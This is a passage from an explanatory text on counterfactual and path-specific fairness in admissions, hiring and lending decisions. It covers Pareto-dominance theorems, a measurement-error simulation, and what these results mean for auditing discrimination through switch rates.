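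The lottery produces fewer graduates and a less diverse class than the college could otherwise achieve. More generally, Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that policies under path-specific fairness are almost always "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning that some other feasible policy is better according to every decision-maker in a certain set. The dominated policy need not be worse for every group or every applicant. The decision-makers may value diversity to different degrees, but they must agree on how to rank applicants within each group and on which applicants are worth admitting at all. The theorem also assumes that applicants vary smoothly in how desirable they are, without large numbers of exact ties.

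All these decision-makers judge a policy only by who gets in. Someone who thinks it wrong to reject an applicant because of race, whatever the effect on graduation rates, is outside the class, so the theorem can't show that view to be mistaken.

The lottery result also requires that a person with any given score might have had any other score in the other group. If changing race moved everyone's score by the same amount, the college could use a different cut-off for each group and still be counterfactually fair. The same is true of the employer with cut-offs of four and six years when every woman keeps her rank. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such uniform effects are rare. If so, the usual structural equations, which add a fixed amount for race or sex, greatly understate what a decision-maker must give up to be counterfactually fair.

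The loss of accuracy from counterfactual fairness may also be partly an artefact of biased records. In Anthis and Veitch's simulation of measurement error, the counterfactually fair predictor was right 77.0% of the time on the biased data, compared with 82.8% for an ordinary predictor. On data without the error, the counterfactually fair predictor was right 82.0% of the time and the ordinary one 80.3%.

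Silva accepts that a lender may not help applicants by ignoring real obstacles, such as a prejudiced community that makes a business more likely to fail. But he objects to treating the applicant as the only one who can bear that risk. Public funds or tax incentives could cover part of a bank's losses, and a university could help struggling students transfer to another programme.

The theorems have narrower implications for an auditor who wants to detect discrimination. They concern the best policy an organisation could adopt under a strict rule, so they don't reduce the credibility of an estimate that 30% of rejected applicants would have been admitted if they were of another race. But they are a reason not to require a switch rate of zero to pass an audit. A college that gives extra weight to applicants from a disadvantaged group will have flips by design, and the PSR and NSR for each group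 will show whom they favour. A lottery would pass despite ignoring applicants' achievements, because its switch rate is zero if the auditor keeps each person's draw the same.
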